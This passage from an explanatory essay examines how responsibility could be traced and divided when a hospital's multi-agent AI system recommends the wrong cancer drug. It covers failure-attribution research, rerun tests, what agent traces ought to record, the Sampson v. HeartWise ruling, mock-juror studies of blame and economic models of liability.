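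The researchers then tested whether a language model, mostly GPT-4o, could do the same job. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The table averages the paper's results over its two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
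| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The method that was best at finding the agent at fault was worse than guessing at finding the faulty step. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and the three methods almost never found the right step in logs of 93 to 130 steps. This is discouraging for hospitals, because a log of several agents working through a long patient record could easily be that long.

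These methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. On one system, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A hospital could therefore use them to decide which agent to repair first, but an expert witness could not responsibly rely on their result for a single patient.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) had three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, examine logs step by step, and they found the right step in 11% to 32% of failures, depending on the model and the test set. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was much worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, since *DeFA* (2026) notes that a newer test set accepts more than one answer for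 some failures.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that failure attribution depends on how the software presents the trace as well as on which model reads it. A hospital that stores its agents' messages as one long block of text may therefore make a later investigation harder.

Canale and Soulis avoid disputed labels by testing whether a model can repair a failure. They gave 13 recent models the logs of 62 failed tasks from a simulated online shop and let each model change one action. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 points more than the placebo did, but five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. This result is more encouraging, though unlike a hospital, the simulated shop behaves identically every time.

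A successful repair also may not identify the agent at fault. In the invented case, an investigator could correct the recommendation by having the radiology agent ask for the biopsy report, even though that agent had done its job correctly. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not address the earliest cause of the failure.

In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), each agent reviews its own part in a failure, then votes privately on which component was responsible, which can include a piece of hardware or a person. One of the test systems was a simulated team for robot-assisted walking therapy in children. Private voting after independent self-assessment beat a single outside model in all nine comparisons, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to blame the same component,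 often wrongly. The same false consensus affects clinical recommendations, so a hospital that asks its agents what went wrong should collect their answers separately.

### Rerunning the invented case

The rerun test identifies more than one decisive error for the patient with the EGFR mutation. If an investigator adds the mutation to the history agent's timeline and reruns the later agents, the guideline agent should recommend osimertinib, so the omission was decisive. If she instead corrects only the guideline agent, so that it no longer treats a missing result as negative, the system should request an EGFR result before choosing a drug. That error was also decisive, provided that somebody then finds the scan.

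Correcting either mistake would have prevented the harm. Zhang and colleagues' rule would assign blame to the history agent because it acted first. This gives engineers a sensible place to start, but the order in which two agents ran is weak evidence of which agent's builder was more careless.

Now suppose the guideline agent also had an old edition of the guideline, which recommended durvalumab whether or not the patient had the mutation. Correcting only the timeline would no longer prevent the wrong recommendation, because the old guideline would still lead to durvalumab. Updating only the guideline would not prevent it either, because the agent would still assume that a patient with no listed mutation did not have one.

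| What the investigator corrects | Original case: guideline agent assumes a missing result is negative | Variation: it also has an old guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Durvalumab | Durvalumab |
| The timeline | Osimertinib | Durvalumab |
| The guideline agent's assumption (original) or its guideline edition (variation) | Waits for a result | Durvalumab |
| Both | Osimertinib | Osimertinib |

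In the variation, neither problem passes the rerun test, though together they explain the whole failure. *DCFA* (2026) proposes that when no single correction is enough, investigators should blame the step whose correction reduces the failure most. Here neither correction alone reduces the failure, so the rule doesn't identify a step to blame. Investigators have to test corrections in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional suspected step.

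Shapley values would give the same answer in both cases. If preventing the wrong drug is worth 1, each mistake gets a half whether it was necessary or sufficient. The equal split also ignores how easily each developer could have prevented the mistake, which was the main argument for making developers pay.

A rerun also covers only what the software did, so an automatic investigation limited to the agents could never find the hospital at fault for storing the scan as an image or the oncologist at fault for not opening it.

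### What a trace has to store

The invented patient's cancer spreads eight months after her oncologist signs off. By then her record will have changed, and the developer may have updated the model. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies randomness and hidden state (information that affects a run but is missing from its log) as obstacles to reconstructing what an agent did. Canale and Soulis accept a reconstruction only if every recorded step reproduces its original output exactly.

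A hospital probably can't meet that standard for a commercial model that runs on somebody else's computers, but it can store enough to make a useful rerun possible:

| What to store | What it would show in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Every file in the record that day, and whether the software opened it, skipped it or failed to read it | The unread scan |
| A copy of the record as it was then | Whether the biopsy report had already arrived |
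| Each agent's model, version, instructions and settings, including any random seed | Whether the history agent had orders to list missing biomarkers |
| The exact text each agent received and produced | The timeline with no EGFR entry |
| Every search or tool call and its result, including the guideline edition | Whether the guideline was out of date |
| The orchestrator's decisions, including any conflict it resolved | Whether an agent asked for the EGFR result and the orchestrator dropped the request |
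| What the clinician saw, opened, changed and signed | Whether she had any warning of the gap |
| Later corrections and the patient's outcome | When somebody found the mutation, and what happened to her |

The first row matters most for this error and is the easiest to forget, because many logs record only what a program did. The trace should also include each model's written reasoning, although that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its output.

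### From the wrong drug to the injury

In a negligence claim, the patient usually has to show that, more likely than not, she would have avoided the injury if the defendant had not been at fault. The invented patient has to show both that the fault led to treatment with durvalumab and that durvalumab led to a worse outcome than osimertinib would have. The trace and the rerun can help only with the first.

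The second link depends on medical evidence. In an invented example, the cancer spreads within eight months in 60 of 100 patients like her on durvalumab and in 25 of 100 on osimertinib. The right drug would have spared 35 of the 60, or 58%, so the error more likely than not caused the spread. If the figure for osimertinib were 35, the right drug would have spared only 25 of the 60, or 42%, and she would probably lose her case, even with a flawless trace. Some American states soften this more-likely-than-not rule by letting patients claim for a lost chance of a better outcome.

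The but-for test has the same weakness as the rerun test. In the variation with the old guideline, each builder could truthfully argue that the patient would have received durvalumab anyway because of the other's mistake. American courts have long made exceptions for such cases. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Someone who negligently started one of the fires cannot avoid liability by blaming the other. How a court would apply this to two agents is an open question.

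Lawyers expect AI to make causation harder to prove. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* lists disputes over whether a wrong output came from the tool, the way the provider used it, or both, and whether that output caused the injury. These disputes resemble those over human errors, but patients need access to the agents' trace to argue their side. The EU's disclosure rules and presumptions would help patients more than ordinary American rules on proof would.

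### A licence that left decisions to doctors

In one decided case, a court separated a software company's job from a doctor's. In 2015, Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old in Alabama, went to a clinic to find out whether he had inherited the heart defect that had killed his father. The clinic used a screening programme from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran several tests, HeartWise's staff entered the measurements into its software, and the software reported each result as normal or abnormal.

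The report described his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother said a nurse practitioner had in effect told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of an undiagnosed congenital heart condition, and his widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors.

The Alabama Supreme Court ruled on her appeal in May 2023, in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, published by Justia. HeartWise's licence stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise, but the licence was only one of several reasons:

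- Under the licence, HeartWise was responsible for entering the measurements correctly and for having accurate rules in its software. Interpreting scans and making diagnoses was up to the doctors.
- Alicia Sampson had not alleged a mistake in the data entry or the rules, and had no evidence of one.
- Her own heart specialist said he was not criticising HeartWise. He blamed the clinic for using a programme designed for people in their fifties to screen a 29-year-old.
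- The negligence she described was poor medical care, which in Alabama falls under a malpractice law that, as she accepted, did not cover HeartWise.

The court did revive her claim that HeartWise's advertising had misled her husband into thinking the tests would settle whether he had a heart condition. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, because those defendants had never asked the trial judge to dismiss them. It did not decide whether anyone was to blame for the death. Bettelheim's summary, that the licence protected the developer from liability, is therefore only partly right, and HLC's advice that contracts can be a useful defence needs the same qualification.

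The ruling also shows how the but-for test works. The court rejected the fraud claim against the clinic over a sign and brochures in its waiting room because Sampson had already come for his appointment, and nothing suggested that he would have left if the sign had not been there. The evidence about HeartWise's website was mixed. Sampson's sister, a nurse, had recommended the clinic, but his mother testified that the family had also looked at the site before deciding, so a jury could reasonably find that the site had helped persuade him.

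The case suggests that lawyers for the patient with the EGFR mutation should describe the software's mistake precisely. If they claim that the history agent "failed to diagnose" her mutation, the claim could fail for the same reason as Alicia Sampson's. They could instead claim that the agent's builder undertook to supply an accurate history and that the agent skipped a file without reporting it. That claim would concern the builder's own job, and the trace would provide the evidence that Sampson lacked.

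Information was also missing in both cases. One of the clinic's doctors testified that he believed HeartWise received only the measurements from Sampson's ultrasound, not the images, and that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died. The software's report of "normal", like the guideline agent's recommendation, was therefore based on facts that somebody else had selected.

### Few precedents, and none on a tumour board of agents

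HeartWise's software applied fixed rules to measurements and had no language-model agents. Older cases resemble a tumour board even less. For Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), Michelle Mello and Neel Guha looked at 803 American court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them unrelated to health care. The medical cases mostly involved software that manages care, that doctors consult when making decisions, or that runs inside devices such as surgical robots.

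The review appeared more than a year before Microsoft released its orchestrator, so it could not include a case about that system. In *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, Chopard and Musy (2025) write that courts had yet to address claims in which both the user and the manufacturer of an AI may be responsible for harm. A court may since have ruled on a system of several agents, but none of these sources describes such a ruling. Any prediction of how a court would divide blame among a model maker, an agent builder, a hospital and an oncologist is therefore based on cases with simpler software and fewer parties.

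### Whom jurors blame

Because there are so few precedents, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) showed about 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI system advised a doctor on a drug dose and the patient came to harm. The advice was either standard or unusual, and the doctor either followed or rejected it. Participants judged doctors who followed standard advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the advice was unusual, they did not similarly favour doctors who rejected it and gave standard care.

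This differs from the legal theory that a doctor who gives standard care is safe from liability whatever the software recommends. Jurors seem to give some weight to the advice, which would make it riskier for an oncologist to overrule the agents, even for a good reason.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how AI use affects whether people hold a radiologist liable for a missed finding. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and 50% did so when the AI had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found it and the radiologist had not, the figure rose to about 73%. Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI raised false alarms.

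Later work suggests that blame also depends on how doctors use the software. Mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than one who read it only afterwards. This also gives hospitals a legal reason to have someone check the original documents before reading the agents' report, and to record that check.

The oncologist in the invented case most resembles the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleeding. The agents' failure to mention EGFR would give her little protection, since about half the participants still sided with the patient in the radiologist's case. Her position would be worse if the trace showed that one agent had asked for the EGFR result and the orchestrator had left the request out of the report. Jurors might treat the request as a warning she ignored, although she never saw it, so the trace needs to show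 what was on her screen.

These experiments are limited because the participants read short descriptions and answered alone, without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case as a jury would. The experiments also focused on doctors, so they provide little evidence about how much jurors would blame a developer or a hospital.

### When the record determines the best rule

If courts can see only part of what happened, the best liability rule may depend on which part. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) develops this idea in an economic model of AI that acts as a doctor. Tumour-board systems do not act as doctors, but the paper's main argument still applies to them. The model centres on the "legally usable" record, meaning the inputs, logs, warnings, prescriptions, follow-up instructions and outcomes that a court or insurer can use to assign responsibility.

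Chan considers three possible causes of a bad outcome: an avoidable error by the AI, a patient who did not follow the treatment, and the natural course of the disease. If the record shows whether an AI error was the cause, the law can make the AI's side pay for its errors and so give it the right incentive to prevent them. If the record is too vague to show this, there may be no perfect rule. Making the AI's side pay for every bad outcome would encourage caution, but it would also compensate patients who had stopped taking their medicine.

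Few people with lung cancer would skip their tablets because they expected compensation, so that part of the argument is weaker for tumour boards. The natural course of the disease is a bigger problem, because cancer often spreads despite the right treatment. The signing clinician's behaviour may also be hidden, like the patient's. If the record doesn't show whether she checked the original documents, a rule that made developers pay for every error would also cover errors she could have caught, and she would have less legal reason to check.

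In Chan's model, the best liability rule depends on what the record can show. It may be no liability, negligence, strict liability, comparative fault (which divides the damages by each party's share of the fault) or another rule. This gives some support to all three views of responsibility. A detailed trace makes it more practical to hold each party responsible for its own mistakes. If the trace is poor, a hospital that insists on holding individuals responsible may end up blaming the person whose name is on the form.

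When several causes combine, Chan recommends measuring how much each party's conduct added to the responsibility for the harm, instead of looking for a single cause. That suits the invented case, where any one of several corrections would have prevented the error. But somebody still has to choose how to calculate the shares, as in the example with equal Shapley values, and different methods could leave the parties owing very different amounts.

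Chan also warns of "algorithmic defensive design". Developers design both the recommendations and the record, so they can shape the evidence a court will later use against them. A developer worried about lawsuits could add to every report a warning that the clinician must check all outside documents. If the clinician then missed the scan, the record would make her look careless, even though the same warning had appeared for thousands of patients with nothing to find. The developer could also list 40 missing results for every patient, with EGFR in the middle, or not log the files its agent failed to open.

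A warning that helps doctors can look much like one meant to protect the developer from blame. The warning "EGFR: no result found" helps the oncologist because it is specific, appears only when the result is missing, and concerns a fact that changes the treatment. A hospital can judge a developer's warnings by how often they appear and how often doctors find a problem when they follow them up.

The hospital should also decide what the trace contains and write this into the contract before it buys the system. It can test the trace by putting an unreadable scan into an old patient record, running the agents, and giving the trace to someone who doesn't know what is wrong. If that person can't identify the unread scan, a court probably won't be able to either.
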